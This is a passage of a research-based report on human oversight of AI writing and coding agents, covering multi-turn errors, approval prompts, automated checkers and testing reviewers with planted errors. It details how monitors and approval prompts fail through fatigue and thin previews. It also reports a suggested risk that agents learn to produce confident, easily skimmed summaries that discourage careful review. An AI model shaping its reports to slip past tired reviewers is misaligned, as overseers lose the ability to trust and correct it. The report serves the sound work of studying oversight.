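| Confidence in own creativity (1–7) | 4.6 | 5.3 | r = 0.36 | 0.018 |
| Sense of ownership (1–7) | 4.0 | 5.0 | r = 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Credit given to oneself (1–7) | 3.4 | 4.3 | r = 0.32 | 0.029 |
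| Credit given to the AI (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.2 | r = 0.40 | 0.007 |

The d values are in standard deviations, like the g values in the meta-analyses described earlier. For the ratings, r is based on comparing the two people in random pairs, one from each group. An r of 0.50 means that the person who had ideas first reported more ownership in about 75% of pairs, counting ties as half.

The effect on ownership is the clearest result. The difference in the number of ideas could be due to chance, and the variety of each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups. People who used the AI from the start also became less confident in their creativity during the task (from 5.1 to 4.6), while the others' confidence barely changed. One participant who had the AI from the start wrote, "I just read it to make sure that it makes sense."

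The overlap result is less certain than its p-value suggests. Qin and colleagues compared each idea with every suggestion the AI had given that person, then combined the similarities by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This score rises with the number of suggestions. An idea with a similarity of 0.3 to each suggestion scores 0.6 if there were four suggestions and 0.9 if there were nine. So if people who had the AI from the start asked for more suggestions, they would score higher even without copying more.

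The experiment also did not test error detection. Qin and colleagues told participants not to worry about whether their ideas were factual, and did not rate the ideas' quality. An employer could reasonably use the result to plan a brainstorming session, but not to decide how to produce accurate health leaflets.

There is less evidence about images. Qin and colleagues cite an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues in which people who developed ideas with AI help produced fewer and less varied ideas than people without it. It compared using AI with not using it, so it cannot show whether a designer should sketch before using AI.

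### Who writes the first draft

A person can ask an AI to write a draft or to comment on one she wrote. If the AI writes the draft, she has to find errors in a text she did not plan. If it comments on her draft, its mistakes enter the text only when she acts on them, although her own mistakes may remain.

Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, compared having an AI comment on advertising copy with having it write the draft. They measured quality by the clicks the advertisements received on social media. Comments from the AI improved the work of people without expertise in advertising. Having the AI write the draft gave no significant benefit and made experts' advertisements worse, which Chen and Chan attribute to anchoring on the AI's text. However, clicks don't measure accuracy, since a false claim may also attract people.

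According to Qin and colleagues, a 2024 poetry-writing study by McGuire and colleagues found that people who wrote with an AI produced more original work, and had more confidence in their creativity, than people who only edited its text. This is a reason to write with the AI instead of just editing its text when originality matters. But poems have few facts to get wrong, so the finding isn't evidence that people who write this way catch more errors.

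In Welzel and Vincent's writing experiment, described earlier, AI suggestions did not save much time. People who saw a suggestion took 18 minutes on the analytical piece, compared with 15 without one, and 21 minutes on the creative piece, compared with 16, though neither difference was significant. Writers also rated the creative piece as more effort when they had the AI's key points (5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.9; p = 0.04), but this was one of many comparisons and may be a chance result.

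### Requirements that arrive over several turns

People often discover what they want while revising. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can handle requests that become clear only over several turns. They gave models tasks with known answers, each either in a single message or in pieces over several turns. A second language model played the user.

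One task was to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered "three hours" and have to correct itself.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the information arrived over several turns instead of all at once. GPT-4.1's score fell from 97% to 73% on code and from 93% to 46% on database queries. Models gave full answers too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on those answers. They also gave too little weight to what the user said mid-conversation. The gap between a model's better and worse attempts at the same task more than doubled. With GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, two turns were enough to cause the problem.

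In the same experiment, GPT-4o averaged 93% on four kinds of task when it got the whole instruction at once and 59% when it got the pieces over several turns. Restating all the pieces at the end of the conversation raised the average to 77%, and putting them in a single message in a new conversation raised it to 91%. The theatre manager would therefore probably do better to list all her requirements in a new conversation than to add a reminder to the old one.

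The models in that experiment are old, but newer ones have similar problems. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models and found that spreading a task over turns lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points on average. Extra discussion that didn't change the task lowered it by another 4 points. When the simulated user considered a change and rejected it, accuracy fell by 8 points, compared with 6 when the user accepted the change.

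Rejected changes lowered accuracy by almost as much, 7.5 points, when everything was in a single message, so most of the harm seems to come from mentioning the rejected idea at all. Someone starting a new conversation should leave out dropped ideas and state only the current requirements.

The size of the loss depends on the model and the task. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 stayed at 85% or more on code in every multi-turn condition, but models lost more on database queries and mathematics. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found losses in all five models it tested, and the models that did best on single messages did not always lose the least. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), losses persisted when models had access to documents, though at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance. A company choosing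 a model for long drafting sessions should therefore test it on long sessions.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) gives examples of these failures. After a user had revised a price several times, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported one of the old values, similar to the old date reappearing in the theatre email. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more reliable at this. Grok 4.5 correctly recalled that a user had a cat and that lilies are poisonous to cats, then recommended other flowers that are poisonous to them. Asking a model to repeat the requirements is therefore a weak check on whether its draft meets them.

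### Documents edited many times

Models can also lose content outside long conversations. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models a series of edits to real documents from 52 fields, starting a new session for each edit. Each edit was paired with another that reversed it. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one. Without mistakes, the document would return to its original state, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing a correct answer for every edit.

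| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 79% | 72% |

These were the best of the 19 models, and the average model lost about half of the content. The scores weight mistakes by importance, so changing 200 g of butter to 800 g in a recipe lowers the score far more than reordering the ingredients. Models made few errors at a time, but those errors were often severe. Four of the models did about 6 points worse on average when given tools for editing files and running code, although the set-up was basic and a better one might have helped.

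Most models handled Python code almost perfectly. They did much worse on many other documents, including diagrams, weaving patterns and 3D objects stored as text. These were the test's closest equivalent to images, and it did not cover edits to photographs or paintings.

No one looked at the documents between edits. An accountant might notice a missing page immediately but overlook one altered amount among hundreds. Comparing each new version with the previous one would show her every change, including any she had not requested. After a large reorganisation, when nearly every line has moved, she could check the totals and the number of entries instead.

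### Code that has to keep working

Programmers have an advantage over most writers because they can rerun old tests after each change. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used such tests to measure how often a revision breaks something that worked. They took 542 short programming tasks through eight requests each, such as checking for invalid input, accepting more kinds of input and adding a cache. After each request, they reran the original tests.

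In 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, the code lost behaviour that had been correct. The most common cause was new code that conflicted with an earlier requirement. One tool reran the old tests and, if any failed, restored the last working version and let the model try once more. This raised DeepSeek-V3's final score from 76% to 88%, and it was the only remedy that helped all six models, most of which were old by 2026. However, the tool used the same tests as the final evaluation, so its benefit in ordinary work would depend on how complete the programmer's own tests were.

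More recent models have been tested on a harder benchmark, which Orlanski, Roy and colleagues introduced in *SlopCodeBench* (2026). It has 36 programming projects divided into 196 stages. At each stage, an agent has to extend its own earlier code to meet new requirements, without seeing the tests. Later results on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page show that GPT-6 Astra passed the main tests at 69% of stages, all the tests of the new requirements at 32%, and all of those plus every test from earlier stages at only 16%. GPT-5.5 had passed this full set at 15%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on the main tests but worse on the full set.

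The 16% figure makes the agents look worse than a user might find them, because one early mistake counts against every later stage until the agent fixes it. Still, a manager who tried only the main features would approve far more stages than she should. In the stages that account for the gap between 32% and 16%, everything new worked but something from an earlier stage did not.

The code also became harder to review. Orlanski and colleagues measured what they call erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with many branches:

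complexity of a function = number of independent paths through it × √(lines of code)

erosion = complexity in functions with more than 10 paths ÷ complexity in all functions

Erosion rose in 77% of the projects that agents worked through, and the share of wordy or duplicated code rose in about 76%. Agents' code was twice as eroded as code in 473 public Python projects. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the first version but did not slow the decline afterwards. A person who reviews only the final version therefore has more code to read, and that code is harder to follow.

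### Security flaws after repeated revision

Ordinary tests often miss security flaws because the program still does what its users expect. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o revise each of ten secure pieces of code ten times, under four kinds of request. The average number of flaws per piece rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10.

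| Kind of request | Flaws found over ten rounds | Of which critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it more efficient | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve" it, with no details | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

The model added flaws even when asked to improve security. It fixed obvious problems early on, then added unnecessary layers of encryption or replaced standard security code with its own. Shukla and colleagues recommend no more than three rounds without a human review, but they did not test this limit. Nobody reviewed the code between rounds, so the experiment shows what happens when a programmer repeatedly asks for improvements without reading the result.

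Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with newer models. After ten rounds, the number of serious flaws had risen in 10.5% of cases with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. Their figure for GPT-4o was 43.7%, but it includes minor flaws, so the difference does not show how much the models improved. The average number of serious flaws hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell slightly for DeepSeek-V3, because revisions removed flaws in some programs and added them in others.

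These counts came from a scanner that looks for known patterns of unsafe code. It can miss a deleted safety check, because the remaining code may match no unsafe pattern. Chen and colleagues therefore also had Claude Opus 4.5 review code revised by GPT-5-Nano. Claude found more security weaknesses than at the start in 12 of 96 cases (12.5%) with no safeguard, and in 20 of 96 (20.8%) when the scanner rejected unsafe revisions. The researchers suggest that passing the scan led GPT-5-Nano to make riskier changes, but the difference could be due to chance.

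A stricter safeguard reduced the figure to 2.1% but left about 23% of the requested changes undone. It ran the program's tests and the scanner, limited the size of each change and kept a list of security checks that no revision could remove. Like the theatre manager's list, it recorded what must survive a revision before the revision began.

*PRECEPT* (2026) reports that coding agents often reintroduce the same type of flaw in later sessions. A programmer who corrects an agent should therefore also add a test for the flaw, so that she does not have to notice it herself if it returns.

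### Comparisons with a single output

Only some of these studies compare iteration with getting the same work in one output, which is necessary to show that iteration causes errors.

| Finding | Compared with a single output? | Who made the requests? |
|---|---|---|
| Models do worse when requirements arrive over several turns | Yes, on the same tasks | A simulated user |
| Later requests break working code | No, with the first version | A fixed script |
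| Documents lose content over 20 edits | No, with the original document | A fixed script |
| Security flaws accumulate over ten rounds | No, with the starting code | A fixed script |

The last three findings show that errors can build up, but some of those errors might have appeared even if the model had received all the requests at once. A program with eight requirements is harder to write than a program with one, however the programmer asks for it. The experiments on ideas and first drafts also don't show whether the number of turns itself causes errors, because they varied when the AI joined in or what it did, not the number of turns.

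The main reason to expect iteration to help is that a person reads and corrects the work between turns, but none of the studies in the table included this step. A better test would give writers the same brief and, as suggested earlier for conversations, randomly limit some of them to one AI output. Researchers could then count the false statements, lost requirements and departures from the brief in the finished texts.

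### Showing writers what they have taken from the AI

Welzel and Vincent built an editor to make people more aware of the AI's influence as they write. Writers paste in any AI text they have consulted, and bars beside the draft show how closely the draft matches that text. The bars use similarity measures like those described earlier and update as the writer types. The editor does not block copying or tell the writer what to change.

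Four students tried it while writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice and thinking aloud. Most noticed the bars move when they copied or paraphrased. One tried to lower them, while another saw low bars and felt able to "rely more on it". The same display can therefore lead one writer to use the AI less and another to use it more.

The trial had four students and no comparison group, so it shows only that people notice the bars and sometimes respond to them. The bars also measure resemblance rather than accuracy, so they fall when a student rewords a false statement, even though the error remains and may now be harder to trace to the AI. The editor could help a teacher who wants students to do more of their own writing, but catching false statements would still require checking the text against its sources.

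## Approving an agent's plans and actions

A coding agent does much more between messages than a chatbot revising a letter, where the user can read each version before asking for the next. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each user message led to an average of about ten actions, such as reading a file, changing code or running a command. Most of these actions are harmless, but one could delete a database or publish a password. Whoever sets up the agent has to decide which actions need a person's approval, and whether that person also reviews a plan beforehand or the finished work afterwards.

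### How a coding agent stops for permission

In Claude Code, a language model proposes an action, the program around it carries the action out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. The program checks its permission rules before each action. It lets the model read and search files without asking the user, because this changes nothing. In manual mode, the program stops before it runs a command or changes a file and shows the user the proposed action. She can approve it, reject it or choose "don't ask again". The agent can also present a plan for the whole task and wait for her to approve it.

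Stopping constantly for approval defeats part of the purpose of an agent, so users look for ways to avoid it. They can turn off the approval prompts or run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

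Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a compromise in which changes to files within the project go ahead without approval, because programmers can inspect and undo them later. A second AI model checks riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they could not lead it to a bad decision. The analysts who adopted their agent's preferences in the farming trial had no such protection. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to prompting the user for approval.

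### What a person can catch at each point

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records for an online shop. The agent plans to treat records with the same email address as duplicates, which would also merge the records of family members who share an email address. It then connects to the live database instead of a test copy.

| When she reviews | What she sees | What she could catch | What she might miss |
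|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | The plan | The rule about email addresses | The live database, which the plan doesn't mention |
| During the work | Each command | The name of the live database | The rule, which is inside a script that the command runs |
| After the work | The merged records | Families merged into one customer | The chance to prevent the damage |

Reviewing each action is less effective than it sounds because the approval prompt often doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a set-up script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that the most common prompts in products, which show a single command, give users the least information. Plans and previews of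 file changes give them more.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested review before and during the work. In the study, 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six simulated everyday tasks. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

Two of the tasks show why the timing matters. In one, the user wanted two currency exchanges, but the plan put both in a single step and the agent could take only one action per step. Nobody who had to accept the plan succeeded, even if they reviewed every action, because they could not add a step once the agent had started. Of those who could edit the plan, 10% to 13% succeeded. In the other task, the plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. It succeeded for 3% to 6% of people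 who let it work alone and for 22% to 23% of those who reviewed its actions.

An agent's work still needs review after a good plan. Across the experiment, 717 tasks had a plan that met every requirement, but the agent got 235 of those tasks wrong.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its subscription plans in August 2026. To justify the change, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, and concluded that many users were approving commands by reflex.

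The approval rate alone cannot show how carefully users review prompts. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 prompts ask for something dangerous. A careful user might reject all 5, plus 25 harmless commands because she would rather do the work another way. A bored user might reject 30 prompts at random and would probably catch none of the dangerous ones. Both would approve 97%. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

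The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that users read them more carefully either. A user may reject a plan because she dislikes one of its many choices. If she objected to 3% of choices, she would reject 3% of single actions and about 39% of plans with 16 choices. She may also reject a sound plan because reading it made her realise she wants something else.

Users' settings are better evidence that they had stopped reviewing commands. In June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule allowing any command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers nearly equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. For these users, auto mode would add checks where there had been few or none.

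### Testing users with a dangerous command

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Testers rejected the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

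| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If both had reviewed every command, they would together have caught 89.6%, barely more than the automated check alone. A company that keeps manual approval as a backup to an automated check may therefore get very little from it.

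Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's catch rate stayed the same. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but people who click through prompts quickly may also reach the fiftieth prompt more often, which could explain part of it.

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it disappeared. A programmer might read a command more carefully if it could erase a month of her work. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic did not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so we can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. The study measured how people typically click through prompts and did not test how well a security specialist could review a few important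 ones.

The automated check did somewhat worse in an earlier test on real mistakes. Anthropic ran it on 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in employees' sessions, and it missed 17% (95% confidence interval about 9% to 30%). In the misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At the time, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. The August announcement still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

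Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, but only those that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, as graded by an AI model.

Leaving those sessions out could reverse the result. Suppose the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The tester study is better evidence because it compared the person and the automated check on the same commands.

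### Asking less often

Sending more actions to a person can make an agent less safe if it tires her. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a reviewer whose attention runs down, although it did not test real reviewers. A simple formula shows the trade-off:

catch rate = share of dangerous actions that reach the user × share of those she rejects

Suppose a user rejects 17% of dangerous commands during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, similar to the testers. If she reviews 200 commands in a session, and a dangerous one is equally likely at any point, she will catch about 8% of the dangerous ones. If a filter automatically approves most commands and shows her only 20, she will catch 17% of the dangerous ones she sees. She therefore catches more dangerous commands with the filter as long as it shows her more than about 47% of them.

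Users may be poor at writing such a filter themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some had an AI model review the actions, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The rules stopped fewer actions that went too far than either other method did. But people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far, so asking them at the time was not reliable either.

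Reports of real accidents also suggest that too many prompts and too few can both cause problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, they had approved prompts that gave too little information; some reports involved both problems. These numbers can't establish which practice is more dangerous, because the reports leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

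### Whether people can judge a plan

If people review single commands badly, having them review the plan instead may not help. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Three of the six original plans had flaws. Averaged across the tasks, participants who could not edit the plans distrusted about 13% of the flawed ones and about 13% of the correct ones, so their trust did not indicate which plans were sound.

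Some of this trust was reasonable, because one of the flawed plans still led to the right outcome 78% of the time when the agent worked alone. The comparison between flawed and correct plans is also inexact, since the flawed ones all involved money or repairs and the correct ones involved alarms and travel. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look right. One participant found no "space for improvement" in them.

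Letting people edit the plans improved the currency plan but slightly reduced the quality of plans overall, because people damaged some that were already correct. On a task about setting alarms, the agent succeeded for 89% to 95% of people who had to accept its plan, but for only 75% to 82% of those who could edit it. Across all six tasks, success ranged from 47% to 56% and did not differ significantly between the groups. People who got involved also reported more mental effort and less confidence.

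He and colleagues conclude that reviewing actions helped more consistently than reviewing plans, which seems to contradict the case for concentrating on plans. But their participants had to learn an unusual plan format and carry out tasks that someone else had chosen. A programmer who rejects a plan for her own software may know much better what it should contain. Today's agents also write better plans than GPT-3.5 did, so she has fewer flaws to find and could spoil more good steps with her changes.

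Asking people questions about a plan might help them judge it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, and the draft repeated it. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

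People who identified assumptions overrelied least, and people who considered a failed step overrelied most. The difference between them was significant (p = 0.008), but neither group differed significantly from the one that just clicked "Proceed". The abstract's statement that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong. Participants rated answering both kinds of question as most helpful, even though doing so did not significantly reduce overreliance.

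An analysis in the appendix leaves it unclear whether the assumptions question helped or hurt. Adjusted for differences between people and tasks, accuracy was 33% with the question and 52% without any question, which reverses the order in the main results. Ghosh and colleagues may have counted mistakes as correct answers in this analysis, since it also makes the tasks with errors look easier, which contradicts their other results. If they did, the question raised accuracy from 48% to 67% rather than lowering it from 52% to 33%. A designer should test such a question before adding it to a product.

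The experiment also did not test a true checkpoint, because the draft was already finished when people answered the questions. In separate interviews with 12 people, five went to the draft first and four began with the plan. If an agent shows both at once, the user may barely look at the plan.

### Reviewing the finished work

A review at the end lets the programmer see everything the agent changed, and it interrupts her only once. It suits work that she can undo, such as changes to code that no customer uses yet. It comes too late to prevent an email to the wrong customer or the deletion of a database with no backup.

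Some evidence suggests that people review AI-written code less than other code. Programmers usually propose changes as a "pull request", which colleagues can discuss before adding it to the main program. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and colleagues in which pull requests written partly by AI received fewer comments and reviews than those written only by people, and programmers accepted them faster. The changes may have been simpler, so this does not prove that reviewers were careless. But a company that removes permission prompts because it expects people to review the code later should check that these reviews take place.

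Waiting until the end can also leave the reviewer with too much to check at once. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming work at intermediate points to confirming it all at the end. This measured what people liked, not how many errors they caught. Still, a programmer who checks the rule for merging customers before the agent writes code based on it has less to redo if the rule is wrong.

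### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions and interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40%. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it next stops.

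Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users can stop it by rejecting a prompt, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Salerno and colleagues found a similar mix of methods when they interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants set limits in advance, watched the agent work or reviewed the result. How closely they checked depended on the risk, their trust in the agent and the time available.

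Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching an error. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. The figures do not measure how many errors passed without an interruption.

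A user can interrupt an agent only while watching it, and only if the action takes long enough to stop. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran more than 45 minutes by January 2026, and few people will watch a screen that long. A deletion may finish before the user has read the command, so users still need a block or a checkpoint for anything they can't undo.

The agent can help by recognising when it needs a decision. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches. However, these questions will not alert the user to mistakes that the agent has not noticed.

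### Whether overseeing an agent makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues build on Bainbridge's point that unused skills fade, and argue that overseeing an agent wears people down. Someone who no longer does the work has less basis for judging the agent's next request and more reason to rely on shortcuts. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

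They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. Tired users are more likely to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training could reward agents for writing them, which would discourage careful review. This could happen even if no developer intended it.

The fall in the testers' catch rate supports the claim about fatigue, but it happened within a session, so it isn't evidence that people lose skills over months. Mitchell and colleagues suggest the feedback loop is possible but do not show that it has occurred. Losing expertise would still be harmful. Anthropic found verifiable evidence of success in only 15% of Claude Code sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise.

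One reply is that automated checks can take over the repetitive approvals so that people can concentrate on plans and results. This would fit how people already divide the work with agents, since users in the same Claude Code data made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it. It would also relieve people of a task that the testers did badly. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automating checks that need no judgement and having people review related changes together.

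But nobody has shown that the attention saved goes to plans and results. Anthropic reports that teams and enterprises using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. These users may have been more productive to begin with, but if auto mode caused the increase, their colleagues have more finished work to review. The automated check does not replace that review, because it looks for dangerous or unauthorised actions. In the customer database example, if the agent used a test copy, the check could correctly allow every command even though the rule for merging families was wrong.

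Mitchell and colleagues therefore argue that better tools are not enough and that employers should also schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They also recommend that an agent's work be approved by someone who does not benefit from its approval. The programmer who wants her database finished by Friday could still direct the agent, but a colleague without that deadline would decide whether to run the script on real customers.

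## Testing whether human review catches errors

A colleague without a deadline may be freer to reject a bad script, but the company doesn't know whether she would notice the problem. The most direct way to find out is to give her scripts it knows are bad and count how many she rejects. Anthropic did this kind of test with a dangerous command, which its 1,053 testers rejected in only 14% of sessions.

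Two data protection regulators suggest testing reviewers with exercises they call "mystery shopping". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes deliberately introducing misleading data or outputs and checking whether reviewers detect them. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office lists a similar exercise as an option in its audit guidance, *Human review*.

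### A procedure with planted errors

Suppose an AI recommends granting or refusing each application to a city's benefits office, and an officer makes the decision. The office could test her review as follows:

1. Define the errors that matter, such as refusing a family that qualifies or paying one that doesn't, and decide what catch rate (error detection rate) the office needs.
2. Prepare planted errors, preferably from mistakes the AI has really made. Someone outside the review team should confirm that an officer could spot each one from the documents she has.
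3. Mix them into ordinary work in small numbers, along with correct recommendations that the office has already verified.
4. Record each decision, the reason for any rejection, the time spent and the documents opened.
5. Intercept the planted cases before a letter or payment goes out.
6. Calculate the catch rate and the false-rejection rate (underreliance rate).
7. Repeat the test late in a shift.
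8. If officers catch too few errors, change the workflow and test it again with new ones.

For the first step, the office can work backwards from the errors it is willing to let through:

required catch rate = 1 − (tolerated error rate ÷ AI's error rate)

If the AI is wrong on 4% of applications and the office will tolerate uncaught AI errors on 1%, officers have to catch 75% of the AI's errors. This calculation leaves out the errors officers add by rejecting correct recommendations, so the office needs a separate limit for those.

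Recorded review times are useful mainly when they are very short. An officer who approves a twelve-page application in three seconds has not read it, but one who takes ten minutes may have been doing something else. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also suggests regularly giving reviewers a case to decide without the algorithm. This could reveal whether they can still do the work themselves, an ability Bainbridge worried that operators would lose if they only monitored.

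### How many errors to plant

If officers catch 15 of 30 planted errors, their true catch rate could easily be higher or lower than 50%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives the plausible range:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Planted errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
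|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| 15 of 30 | 50% | 33% to 67% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 200 of 400 | 50% | 45% to 55% |
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 74% to 97% |

If officers catch 15 of 30 planted errors, the office can conclude that its review falls short, because even the top of the interval is below the 75% standard. Catching 27 is not quite enough to show that they meet the standard; they would need to catch 28. A test with only ten planted errors can reveal a review that catches almost nothing, but it can't distinguish a mediocre review from a good one.

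The false-rejection rate needs an interval too. If officers reject 10 of 200 verified recommendations, the rate is 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 9%.

These intervals assume that each result is independent. An office that shows the same three errors to ten officers has 30 results, but on only three errors. If one error is unusually obvious, nearly everyone will catch it. Thirty different errors spread across the staff would be much more informative.

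Comparing how well officers catch errors in two parts of a shift requires more planted errors than most people would expect. If officers catch 15 of 30 in the morning and 9 of 30 in the last hour, the rate has fallen by 20 points, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of 41. To have a good chance of confirming a 20-point fall, the office would need roughly 90 planted errors in each period. It can spread them over several months, as long as nothing else about the work changes.

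Five errors per officer are far too few to rank individual officers. An officer who catches 2 of 5 has a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 77%, and one who catches 4 of 5 has an interval of 38% to 96%. Because these intervals overlap so much, a manager who disciplined the first officer and praised the second might be responding to luck.

### Costs, ethics and adaptation

Reviewing 30 planted applications at six minutes each takes only three hours of officers' time. Preparing them takes longer, because each one needs a believable set of documents and a mistake that someone has confirmed. The office must also make sure no planted refusal reaches a real family. Using copies of closed cases with invented names reduces that risk, but an officer who looks up a name and finds no record will know the application is a test.

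Planting errors also means deceiving staff. An employer can make this fairer by announcing that tests will take place, without saying when, and by using the results to judge the workflow instead of the person. A badly explained test could also make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm, which is the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can have this effect. It describes Polish employment offices where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff feared punishment for mistakes and rarely went against the algorithm.

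Reviewers might also learn that planted errors always involve payslips, or warn each other when one appears. If they think a test is under way, they might reject more of everything, which would raise both the catch rate and the false-rejection rate. The measured catch rate is therefore probably closer to the best reviewers can do than to what they do on an ordinary day.

To check whether planted errors are as hard to catch as the AI's natural ones, the office can have someone re-examine a random sample of real applications and work out what share of the natural errors officers caught. If officers catch 80% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones, the planted errors are too easy or too recognisable.

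Adaptation can be useful if it makes people more careful all the time. Airport security relies partly on this effect. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screener whether she caught them. An employer that plants errors in AI output should likewise tell reviewers afterward which errors it planted, because they might otherwise conclude that the AI makes far more mistakes than it does.

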